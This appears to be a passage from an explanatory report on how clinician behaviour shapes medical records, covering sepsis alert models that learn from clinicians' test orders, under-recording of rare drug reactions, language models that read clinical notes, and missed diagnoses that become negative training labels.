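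A developer can also keep every patient and estimate the missing values. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) shows that this can leave the error unchanged. Staff had measured lactate on the first day in about half of the 11,362 intensive-care stays in the data. Of the patients with a measurement, 18.4% died in hospital, compared with 10.3% of those without.

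Delord trained a model only on the measured patients, using age, heart rate, level of consciousness and other features recorded for nearly every patient. When applied to the unmeasured patients, the model predicted that 12.3% would die. The features therefore accounted for about six of the eight percentage points of difference in mortality between the groups. The other two came from something associated with having a lactate test that wasn't in the model. Ventilation is one candidate, since 78% of the measured patients were on a ventilator, compared with 44% of the unmeasured patients.

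Delord next estimated each unmeasured patient's lactate level from measured patients with similar features, and used a model that included lactate. The model still overestimated deaths by 2.0 points. Delord also proved that the two errors must be equal when an analyst fills gaps this way. If doctors choose whom to test using only the features in the model, there is no error, however selective they are. If they also respond to something else, the values are missing not at random, and the estimates give untested patients the lactate levels of tested ones. Delord could detect the problem because hospitals know which patients died, whether or not they were tested. For a disease that only a test can reveal, the untested patients' outcomes would be missing too.

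### Sepsis alerts before and after the first order

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. Epic sells one of the most widely used warning systems. The early version is a regression model developed on records from three health organisations. It gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

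Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The record doesn't show when a doctor first thought of sepsis, so they needed a *recognition proxy*, a recorded act that stands in for that moment. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier:

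| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sensitivity and PPV are calculated at the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of six. In the last row, the alert was no better than chance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a doctor picking patients at random would have been right about as often.

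The AUROC was 0.49 using scores from before the first test order (lactate or blood culture) and 0.55 using scores from before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). Doctors usually test before they treat, so this difference fits the idea that the model was relying on signs of their suspicion. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that such data may enter the record too late to help clinicians start treatment sooner.

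Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. The company has an obvious interest, but both findings can be true. An alert that arrives after the first blood culture may still speed up a slow response, or reach a nurse who didn't know what the doctor suspected. That benefit would come from helping a team act faster on an existing suspicion, whereas hospitals that buy an early-warning system presumably expect it to alert them before clinicians suspect anything.

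Epic released an updated version of its sepsis model in November 2022, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes. The early version used the same weights everywhere, while each site trains the updated one on local data. The updated model combines many small decision trees and is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this range fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

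Epic's updated version may well be much better, but we can't credit the new software with the whole difference between a fall of 0.15 and a fall of 0.02. The studies also used different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis, and only Kamran and colleagues counted fluids as a sign of recognition. Results for the early version alone vary widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across validation studies.

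The size of a fall in AUROC is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on clinicians. Yang and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off removes the orders but also changes which patients and which hours are in the test. Kamran's septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The highest score over several days has more chances to be high than the highest over a few hours, which could help explain how an AUROC ends up slightly below 0.5.

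The contrast shows that a sepsis model can rank patients accurately before the first order. Developers therefore can't excuse a poor result as unavoidable, and each model has to be tested rather than assumed to fail as the early one did. But the same four-system validation found that the updated version, despite ranking patients well, had a low PPV and a high alert burden.

### What a recognition proxy can establish

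Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 11:00, the model raises an alert at 11:20, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 13:00. The alert came 100 minutes before the patient met the criteria, but 20 minutes after the doctor ordered the test. The usual checks for leaked future data would find nothing wrong, because the order was already in the record at 11:20.

Patients can meet the formal criteria for sepsis hours after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that flagged sepsis six hours before that point would have been an hour behind them. Doctors on a ward are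 probably slower, because they have other patients and nobody has picked out the relevant facts for them. At Michigan, where the criteria were different, the median antibiotic order came only 55 minutes before the patient met them.

No proxy shows exactly when a clinician recognized sepsis. A note that mentions possible sepsis comes closest, but doctors often write it hours later. Orders have clear times, but some hospitals test lactate routinely. At Michigan, 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, which are bundles that a doctor can request together, so some may have reflected protocol rather than suspicion. Treatment comes later still, and a diagnosis code may be dated after discharge. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to name their proxy before the evaluation starts and then repeat the analysis with other proxies. The evidence that a model flags sepsis before clinicians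 do is much stronger if it holds for every plausible proxy, not just a convenient one.

Even then, a developer can claim only that the model's prediction came before the order. The doctor may have been worried for an hour before she placed it, and the nurse may have been checking the patient more often during that hour. The updated Epic model uses vital signs and nursing assessments, so its good performance before the first order could still depend partly on the actions of staff who were already concerned. Yang and colleagues propose requiring an independent judgement to support any claim that a model recognised a change before clinicians could confirm it. Reviewers would see each file only as it stood at a given hour, with patients who later had complications mixed in with those who didn't, and decide whether something was already visibly wrong. The paper reports no trial of this method.

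Deleting the orders from a model's inputs wouldn't remove the clinicians' judgement either, because all their activity reflects it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Beaulieu-Jones and co-workers of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. Its models used only administrative data and a record of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, and they came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. The comparison is rough because it relied on other researchers' published figures. The result also doesn't show that laboratory values are worthless, since doctors act on them and much of the information therefore reaches the model through what the doctors do next.

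### Why more hospitals don't separate the patient from the care

*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers generally can't use ordinary records, however many they have, to separate what a lactate level reveals about the patient from what the order for the test reveals about the doctor. The result concerns *identification*, which is whether an unlimited amount of the same kind of data could settle a question.

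To find out how much lactate levels would reveal about the risk of death across all patients at one hospital, an analyst needs the levels of those nobody tested. If doctors order the test because they expect a high level, the tested patients don't represent the rest, and many different sets of levels would fit the record equally well. Shahin and colleagues constructed two such sets in a small example. The lactate level and the doctor's order together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome in one set and 0.556 bits in the other, although the analyst would see the same data in both.

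Many programs need a number in every field, so analysts often enter a code such as −1 for patients who had no lactate test. The lactate column then records who was tested as well as the measured levels. If the column predicts death, the prediction may come entirely from whether clinicians ordered the test.

Comparing hospitals looks more promising, since medical habits vary from place to place and human biology should not. Shahin and colleagues test this idea with invented numbers. Two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, and a model flags 90% of those with sepsis and 10% of those without it as high risk. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of those without it. The only difference is that 300 patients have sepsis at hospital A and 700 at hospital B.

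At hospital A, the model flags 270 patients with sepsis and 70 without. Of these 340 patients, 230 (67.6%) die. At hospital B, it flags 630 with sepsis and 30 without, and 510 of these 660 (77.3%) die. Mortality among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at B only because a larger share of the flags there are correct.

Now suppose that the flag is never wrong. Hospital A has 340 patients with sepsis and hospital B has 660, and B's care is less effective, so 77.3% of its sepsis patients die compared with 67.6% at A. Among patients without sepsis, 32.4% die at B and 22.7% at A. The record contains exactly the same numbers as before for patients flagged, deaths among them, and deaths among the other patients. But moving a patient with sepsis from A to B now raises his risk of dying by 9.6 percentage points, whereas it would not change his risk if the hospitals differed only in their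 patients.

About 340 flagged patients per hospital would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but even a million would only measure it more precisely, not reveal its cause. Likewise, the updated Epic model's AUROC varied from 0.82 to 0.92 between health systems, and that spread alone can't show whether the patients or the care differed. Agreement between hospitals doesn't prove shared biology either, because differences in care could cancel out. But exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so Shahin and colleagues accept agreement as some support for shared biology.

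The proof assumes that the flag makes errors at the same rate in both hospitals. This favours the analyst, because differing rates would add more possible explanations. The proof also assumes, more doubtfully, that neither the test nor the flag affects survival. In practice a high lactate often leads to treatment, and the paper acknowledges that the problem then takes another form. The paper is purely mathematical and uses no patient data, so it doesn't show how often researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion.

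Knowledge from outside the record can narrow the possible explanations. If experts reviewed a sample of cases and found the flag wrong for 2% of patients, a difference in patients could explain at most 2.9 of the 9.6 points.

Testing everyone helps too. Many hospitals take a blood count from nearly every patient they admit, so the model has no ordering decision to learn and doesn't have to guess about an untested group. But the hospitals would still have different patients. A test that identified sepsis perfectly would solve that problem too. In the example, it would find sepsis in 30% of patients at A and 70% at B, with the same mortality at both.

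Few illnesses have a perfect test, but two imperfect tests for sepsis can be enough to compare mortality fairly between two hospitals if staff give both tests to every patient. The six unknowns are the share of patients with sepsis at each hospital and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. The combinations of positive and negative results give three independent proportions per hospital, or six in total, so an analyst can solve for all the unknowns. This works only if the hospitals have different shares of sepsis, each test is equally accurate at both, and whether a patient has sepsis is the only thing that links the two test results and the outcome. An analyst can't confirm these assumptions from the record, but most of them concern laboratory tests, which outsiders can study more easily than the way two hospitals treat their patients.

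### Models that predict the next entry

The developer of a risk predictor chooses its features and can leave out blood cultures, but a next-event model trains on the whole sequence of results, medicines and procedures. If doctors at the training hospitals usually follow a lactate test with antibiotics and later add a sepsis code, the model learns that order of events, and its simulation of a patient's future includes the decisions of the people treating her.

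A forecast of sepsis therefore combines the chance that the patient becomes septic with the chance that somebody notices, orders tests and records it. The close match between Comet's simulated diagnoses and the real records doesn't separate these two chances, since a model could achieve it by learning clinicians' habits well. Pooling patients from many health systems doesn't separate them either, for the reason explained in the two-hospital example.

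A developer could still measure how strongly such a model depends on a particular act by giving it the same patient history with and without a pending blood culture, then generating a few hundred futures from each version. If sepsis appears in 5% of the futures without the culture and 20% of those with it, the pending test alone has quadrupled the estimate. Repeating this for hundreds of patients would show which acts the model relies on most.

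A model's dependence on clinicians' suspicion would matter most when testing practice changes. If a hospital started testing lactate in everyone with a fever, the test would no longer show that a doctor was worried. A model trained on older records would still treat being tested as a bad sign, and would overestimate the risk for many feverish patients until someone retrained it.

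## Why rare drug harms go missing

A sepsis model can use clinicians' suspicion because sepsis is common enough for them to suspect it. Many harmful effects of medicines are so rare that a doctor may never see one, or may mistake it for something else. An *adverse drug reaction* is harm caused by a medicine at a normal dose (cancer doctors usually call it toxicity). Rare reactions are missing from the data because few studies treat enough patients for one to occur, and when one does occur, clinicians and coders often record nothing to indicate that a drug caused it.

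### How many patients it takes to see one case

Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, so the risk p is 0.0001. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p. All of n patients escape with probability (1 − p)^n, which for a small p is very close to e^(−np). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none must be 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p.

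Researchers would therefore have to treat about 30,000 patients. This calculation is called the *rule of three*. It also works in reverse. If none of n patients had the reaction, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use this form of the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a reaction that never appeared in the trials.

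Those trials include far fewer than 30,000 patients. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* cites a British review of applications from the late 1980s, in which companies had tested successful new drugs on a median of 1,480 people. The paper found that later programmes were only slightly larger. An international guideline for long-term medicines recommends 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, with at least 100 treated for a year. A programme of 1,500 patients has a 14% chance of including even one case of the liver failure. If it includes none, it rules out only risks above 1 in 500. If a harm takes a year to develop, finding no cases among 100 patients rules out only risks above 3%.

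Most rare reactions can therefore be discovered only after approval, and only if somebody records them. With a capture rate s, the number of patients needed for a 95% chance of at least one recorded case rises to 3/(ps). In the emergency department study described below, the capture rate was 3.4%, which raises the number from 30,000 to about 880,000. A single case seldom convinces anyone, and a 95% chance of at least three recorded cases requires about 1.85 million patients.

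A study that follows its own patients avoids most of this loss. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* describes plans for such a study of a plant-based medicine used to control bleeding. An earlier survey found reactions in 0.079% of patients, so by the rule of three, following about 3,800 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The researchers plan to enrol 20,000 because they also want to estimate the rate precisely and look for rarer harms. An analyst working from codes with a capture rate of 3.4% would need about 112,000 patients for the same chance of finding a reaction.

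The rule of three can also make a reaction look too common. When a reaction appears only after a drug's approval, regulators advise against calculating its frequency from the number of reports and recommend the rule instead. Suppose none of 3,000 trial patients had a reaction whose true risk is 1 in 10,000. The rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, and if that limit becomes the official frequency, the reaction looks ten times as common as it is. A model that learned frequencies from official product information could then overestimate the risk, whereas a model trained on codes would underestimate it.

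### Reactions without a drug code

To measure what the codes miss, researchers need a count of reactions that doesn't depend on them. *Evaluating adverse drug event reporting in administrative data from emergency departments* (Hohl, Kuramoto and colleagues, 2013) reports such a count from two Canadian hospitals. A research pharmacist and the treating doctor separately judged whether a medicine had harmed each of 1,574 patients, and a committee settled the doubtful cases. They identified 221 patients with an *adverse drug event*, a broader term that also covers harm from wrong doses and from medicines a patient failed to take. In the administrative data, 15 of the 221 (6.8%) had a code that clearly pointed to a drug. Among patients whose only event was a reaction at a normal dose, 2 of 59 (3.4%) had such a code.

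This rate is very uncertain because it is based on two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 11.7%. At the upper end, the number of patients needed falls from 880,000 to about 260,000, which is still more than eight times the number needed if every case were on record. The codes also identified a larger share of drug events in patients admitted to hospital (12 of 66, or 18.2%) than in patients sent home (3 of 146, or 2.1%). Part of this gap may come from more thorough coding of hospital stays.

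Searching for a wider range of codes still misses most patients with drug events, and it wrongly flags many more patients without them. When Hohl and her co-workers added codes for conditions that a drug might have caused, such as a stomach ulcer, they identified 62 of the 221 patients who had a drug event. False flags among the 1,353 patients without one rose from 18 to about 166, and the share of flagged patients who had a drug event fell from 45.5% to 27.2%.

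A children's hospital in Liverpool did much better, but only in its cancer unit. *Clinical coding of prospectively identified paediatric adverse drug reactions* (Bellis, Kirkham and colleagues, 2014) compared the hospital's coding with an independent count by a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, who reviewed every unplanned admission for a year and identified 241 reactions. Coders had recorded 76 of them (31.5%) as drug reactions. They had coded 70 of the 115 reactions in cancer patients (61%), but only 6 of the 126 in other children (4.8%). The cancer unit had its own trained coders. Its doctors also filled in a structured form for children admitted with a fever and a low white blood cell count, one of the most common reactions to chemotherapy, and the form had space for other drug problems.

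Cancer patients had 48% of the real reactions but 92% of the coded ones. A model trained on this hospital's codes would predict that medicines hardly ever harm children without cancer, when the main difference was in how reactions were recorded. Better forms and dedicated coders clearly improve recording, but if only some departments have them, the data become less consistent across the hospital.

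Coders in Liverpool had still entered a sign or symptom for 212 of the 241 uncoded reactions, without necessarily mentioning a drug. A child's drug rash, for example, might appear only as a type of purpura. German hospitals show the same pattern. For *Adverse drug events in German hospital routine data* (Kuklik, Stausberg and Jöckel, 2017), reviewers who had not seen the codes read the files of 1,510 patients who had stayed at least ten days. They identified 495 drug events that had begun in hospital. Coders had recorded 12.1% of these as drug-related and another 37.6% as a disease with no mention of a drug. The other half had no matching code.

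An analyst who also has the prescriptions can look for a drug's harms even if nobody blamed the drug. For example, she can compare how often stomach ulcers occur in people who take a painkiller and in people who don't. This works well when the disease is otherwise very rare. But suppose 1% of people get an ulcer anyway and the drug raises the number of cases from 100 to 101 per 10,000 people. She would need more than 15 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Inconsistent coding also makes the search harder. Among the Liverpool children without cancer, 18 cases of a suppressed immune system appeared under 15 different codes.

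### What regulators and clinicians don't hear about

Regulators collect reports of suspected drug reactions separately from hospital codes so that reports of rare harms from many hospitals end up in one place. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. But the four hospitals studied in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) together sent the regulator an average of only 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. They sent 62 in one record year and an average of about seven in each of the other four.

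The researchers used diagnosis codes to select admissions that might be drug-related, read 814 files and confirmed 200 cases, nearly all from a six-month period. They estimate that the hospitals have roughly 500 such admissions a year. They defined drug-related admissions broadly, and more than a quarter of the 200 were poisonings, many of which a doctor might not think to report. But because they searched by code, they can't have found reactions that the coders missed. Lack of time is only a partial excuse for not reporting. Checking a file took a median of one minute and sending a report took eight, which comes to about 40 hours in total.

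Other countries do little better. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%. Even a severe reaction may go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives the example of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its reporting programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. With the same number of cases, the Australian hospital would produce about 18 times as many reports, and would look that much more dangerous to someone comparing the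 two by report counts.

A clinician has to learn of a reaction before anyone can report or code it, and many reactions can be felt only by the patient. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used data from a trial in which 1,566 women had chemotherapy for early breast cancer. Clinicians graded the side effects before each cycle, and the women rated their own symptoms midway and at the end. The clinicians graded fatigue lower than the patient did in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the treatment and the time, and pain lower in 23% to 38%. They graded vomiting, which is hard to overlook, lower in only 5% to 11%.

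Midway through the more intensive treatment, 253 of 658 women reported pain. Clinicians recorded pain in 108 of these women, and also in 95 who reported none. The questionnaire covered the past week and the clinicians' records covered a whole treatment cycle, so they partly described different days. That could explain some of the disagreement in both directions, but not why clinicians gave the lower grade so much more often than the women did.

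Two smaller comparisons disagree about how serious the missing symptoms are. *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* studied women taking tablets that stop tumour cells repairing their DNA. Physicians under-reported fatigue in 67.5% of cases and joint pain in 70.2%, often when the patient had rated the symptom moderate or worse. *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses* also found moderate agreement at best in ordinary outpatient chemotherapy, but clinicians and patients rarely disagreed about severe events. Clinicians probably miss milder symptoms most often. These still matter for rare harms, because a dangerous reaction can begin with a cough or tiredness that a doctor would expect in any cancer patient.

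### Missed cases and false cases

When an analyst compares people who take a drug with people who don't, the kind of coding error determines whether the errors affect both groups equally and cancel out.

Suppose 0.1% of people develop a certain lung disease without the drug and 0.3% develop it with the drug, so the true risk ratio is 3. The equation for recorded labels given earlier shows what the analyst would find among 100,000 people in each group:

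| Codes | Cases on record without the drug | Cases on record with the drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 300 | 3.00 |
| Half of cases missed, no false codes | 50 | 150 | 3.00 |
| Half missed, 99.9% specificity | 150 | 250 | 1.67 |
| Half missed, 99% specificity | 1,049 | 1,147 | 1.09 |
| None missed, 99% specificity | 1,099 | 1,297 | 1.18 |

Missing half the cases halves both risks but leaves their ratio at 3. The analyst would correctly conclude that the drug triples the risk, but would underestimate by half the number of people it harms. Suppose the lung disease is always fatal and the drug prevents 150 other deaths per 100,000 people. The drug does more harm than good because it causes 200 extra deaths per 100,000, but it looks worth taking because the records show only 100.

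False codes do the opposite, lowering the ratio while barely changing the difference between the groups. With a specificity of 99%, about 1,000 healthy people in each group carry the code, alongside the 50 or 150 real cases. The ratio falls to 1.09, which most readers would dismiss as noise, but the difference is still 98 cases, compared with 100 when there were no false codes. The extra cases are still in the data but are much harder to distinguish from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting them, the analyst needs about 16,000 people per group when half the cases are missing and there are no false codes, and nearly 180,000 when 1% of healthy people also have the code. Finding every missed case would raise the ratio only from 1.09 to 1.18, whereas removing nine in ten of the false codes would raise it to 1.67.

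A specificity of 99% is close to the 98.7% that Hohl and colleagues measured for their narrow set of codes. That set covered every kind of drug harm, and a code for one particular reaction should produce fewer false alarms. Accuracy also varies greatly between codes. When Kuklik and colleagues checked diagnoses, reviewers confirmed 94.4% of those coded as a widespread drug rash as drug events. They confirmed only 5.6% for a group of codes for disorders due to opioid use, largely because these often reflected misuse or illegal drugs.

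All the figures in the table apply when coding is equally good in both groups. After a warning about a reaction, doctors may look harder for it in people who take the drug. If they record 75% of cases in those people and 50% in the rest, with no false codes, the ratio rises to 4.5. With a new drug, the ratio could instead be too low, since doctors who don't know of the reaction may attribute the symptoms to the disease they are treating.

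In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models on clinical notes*, Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to interstitial lung disease, which is inflammation or scarring of the lung tissue. It is a potentially fatal side effect of several newer cancer drugs, including *immune checkpoint inhibitors*, which release a brake on the immune system so that it attacks the tumour and sometimes healthy organs. Two lung specialists decided which of 309 cancer patients with a code for the disease really had it. The researchers then compared 20 published rules for finding the disease in claims data with 12 freely available language models, each of which read the claims, the notes or both.

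The best rule that didn't require a specialist's code flagged 51.1% of the patients, and 64.6% of those it flagged had the disease (about 102 real cases and 56 false ones). One language model that read claims and notes together flagged only 24.3%, about 75 patients, and all of them had the disease. Although the model found fewer real cases, the researchers projected that it would distort a drug safety study much less. If a drug's true odds ratio were 3.0, the study would find 1.07 with the rule and 2.67 with the model. (For a rare disease, the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio.) To have an 80% chance of detecting the harm, the study would need 27,200 patients with the rule and 591 with the model.

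The two odds ratios are projections, and nobody has yet run that safety study. None of the 75 flags was an error, but by the rule of three the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. The researchers also tested 36 combinations of model and input, so the most striking result would probably look a little worse on new patients, although the models beat the same baseline rule by 14.3 percentage points of PPV on average. A bigger limitation is that every patient in the study already had a lung-disease code, so the results can't show how many cases the coders had missed, and a drug-safety study would still miss those cases.

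### What language models recover from notes

Someone has to read the notes to find reactions that no coder entered. Reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors have become the usual test case because they are common, can affect almost any organ and until recently had no codes of their own. *A Clinically Grounded Rule-Based Phenotyping Framework for Identifying Immune-Related Adverse Events* applied a set of rules to the structured records of 14,659 patients on these drugs and found moderate to severe reactions in 3.93%. Published estimates for lung cancer patients mostly range from 6% to 14%. The patients differed, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many reactions were missing from the structured records, but a lower rate is what we would expect if some were missing.

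*irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on notes from 442 patients at two American medical centres and in seven drug-company trials. The researchers asked the models whether each patient had experienced each reaction on a list *because of* the drug, then compared the answers with the judgement of clinical experts who had read the records. Sensitivity was 57% at Vanderbilt, 86% at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and 92% in the trials. PPV was 41% or 42% in all three settings, so roughly six in ten of the reactions the models reported were false positives.

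The differences in sensitivity match differences in the text the models read. Each trial patient had a single narrative, written to describe a possible adverse event. The UCSF patients had all gone into hospital because of a reaction, and the models read about seven of the most relevant notes for each. At Vanderbilt, the models read every note, an average of 264 per patient, and some of the patients had no reaction. In a separate Vanderbilt test on single notes, GPT-4o wrongly reported a given reaction in about 3% of the notes without it. At that rate, 264 notes would produce about eight false reports of each reaction per patient.

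To control this, the researchers counted a reaction at Vanderbilt only if enough notes mentioned it, and for GPT-4o the best threshold was 18 notes. This threshold suits a long illness that every visit note mentions, but it discards a brief reaction that one doctor described well in two notes. A single mistaken sentence can also meet the threshold if colleagues copy it into 17 other notes.

Most of the false reports came from confusion about cause. Bejan and his colleagues reviewed 261 of them. In 71%, the patient had the condition, but the note gave another cause or none. In 17%, the note mentioned the reaction only as a possibility, or the reaction was someone else's. Another 8% were real reactions that the human reviewers had overlooked, so the models were slightly more accurate than their scores indicated. The models also missed some reactions because the note and the prompt used different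 terms, such as "liver inflammation" and "hepatitis". Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of that sort, since the ones tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues divided the work into steps. One part of their system decides whether a note describes any of six reactions, and others judge how severe it is, whether the clinician blamed the drug and how certain the clinician was. The system runs the first two steps three times and settles any disagreement. On 263 notes from a Boston medical centre, it achieved an F1 score of 0.92 for current reactions. (F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number from 0 to 1, and is low if either is low.) Without the repeated runs, the score was 0.78. The system scored lower on severity, at 0.66, partly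 because the notes left out details the grading rules require, such as how many times a day a patient with colitis had diarrhoea.

The researchers then ran the system for three months on 884 new notes, without showing the results to clinicians. F1 fell to 0.72 for current reactions and 0.79 for past ones. These scores also include the judgements about blame and certainty, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.92, but the researchers do describe a decline, which they attribute to new note templates, different ways of describing symptoms and a wider range of patients. All the notes came from one health system, and notes at another hospital would differ more.

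The system might still be useful to a person who checks its output. In a randomised experiment, 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without it. With it, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes on which they graded all six current reactions correctly rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. Staff also agreed with one another far more often. Gallifant and colleagues warn that this could be partly because staff accepted the same suggestions, whether or not they were correct, and their experiment couldn't show how much of the agreement came from this.

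Two reviews also suggest using these models to pick out files for a person to read. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 studies in cancer care, in which models that read notes often did better than diagnosis codes. One model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but a PPV of only 15%. These figures are consistent with a reaction in about 1% of the hospital encounters. For a reaction affecting 1 patient in 10,000, an equally accurate model would raise more than 600 false alarms for each real case it found. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) covered 83 studies and found that models are better at spotting an event than at working out what caused it, as Bejan's error analysis would suggest. Most of those studies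 looked back at existing data or used benchmarks.

A note can also omit a drug event that the codes record. *Identifying Adverse Drug Events in Clinical Text Using Fine-Tuned Clinical Language Models* (Kopacheva, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used 395 Swedish notes from patients with a code that suggested a drug event, and a physician found an explicit description of one in only 62% of the notes. Some of the missing descriptions may have been in other notes on the same patients. A model that reads one note at a time would miss those events even though a coder had recorded them.

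No model of this kind can find a reaction that nobody wrote down. If a doctor attributes a patient's cough to the tumour, a system that extracts the doctor's opinion will report that the drug did not cause it. If the patient never mentioned the cough, the symptom won't be in the notes either. The published sensitivities leave out such cases because the reviewers who set the standard worked from the same records. Suppose 100 patients have a reaction and 60 of them tell a doctor about the symptoms. The doctors write down the symptoms of 45 and connect them with the drug in 25. A model that finds 92% of the documented reactions will find 23 of the 100.

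## Atypical illness and untested patients: how missed diagnoses become negative labels

A 66-year-old man comes to an emergency department feeling sick and weak, but without chest pain. One of the arteries supplying his heart is blocked. The doctor diagnoses a stomach infection, orders no heart tests and sends him home. The record of the visit contains a code for gastroenteritis.

Some years later, a developer uses the hospital's records to train a model that predicts heart attacks. The man has no positive heart test and no heart attack code, so he enters the training data as a negative case. If another team builds a model for stomach infections, he becomes a positive case, and both labels are wrong. If he collapsed a week after the visit and an ambulance took him to a different hospital, the first hospital's data would not change.

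Doctors rely heavily on typical symptoms when they decide whom to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital and trained a model to estimate each patient's risk of a blocked heart artery. Among patients with the same estimated risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test those who complained of chest pain. Doctors also seemed to use less information than the records contained. A statistical model best predicted whom they would test with 49 variables, but needed 224 to best predict the test results.

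Software trained on these choices can reinforce them. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a loop in which a model underestimates the risk of patients whom doctors seldom test. Doctors who trust the model then test these patients even less, so the next set of training data has even fewer positive cases from this group.

Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients with typical symptoms, 200 of whom are having a heart attack, and 1,000 with atypical symptoms, 50 of whom are. They test 80% of the typical patients and 10% of the atypical ones, and the test is always right. If testing is unrelated to illness within each group, doctors find 160 heart attacks among the typical patients and 5 among the atypical ones. The true risks are 20% and 5%, a fourfold difference. If untested patients are counted as negative, the recorded risks are 16% and 0.5%, a 32-fold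 difference, because typical patients are also eight times as likely to be tested.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Labels are *selective* when someone's decision determines whose outcome becomes known. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of a judge who refuses bail, so nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released. In medicine, a model trained only on known test results estimates the risk of a heart attack in patients whom a doctor chose to test, which may differ from the risk in all patients who come in.

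Medical statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called *verification bias*, in research on diagnostic tests. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive test. The comparison is biased if doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on the first.

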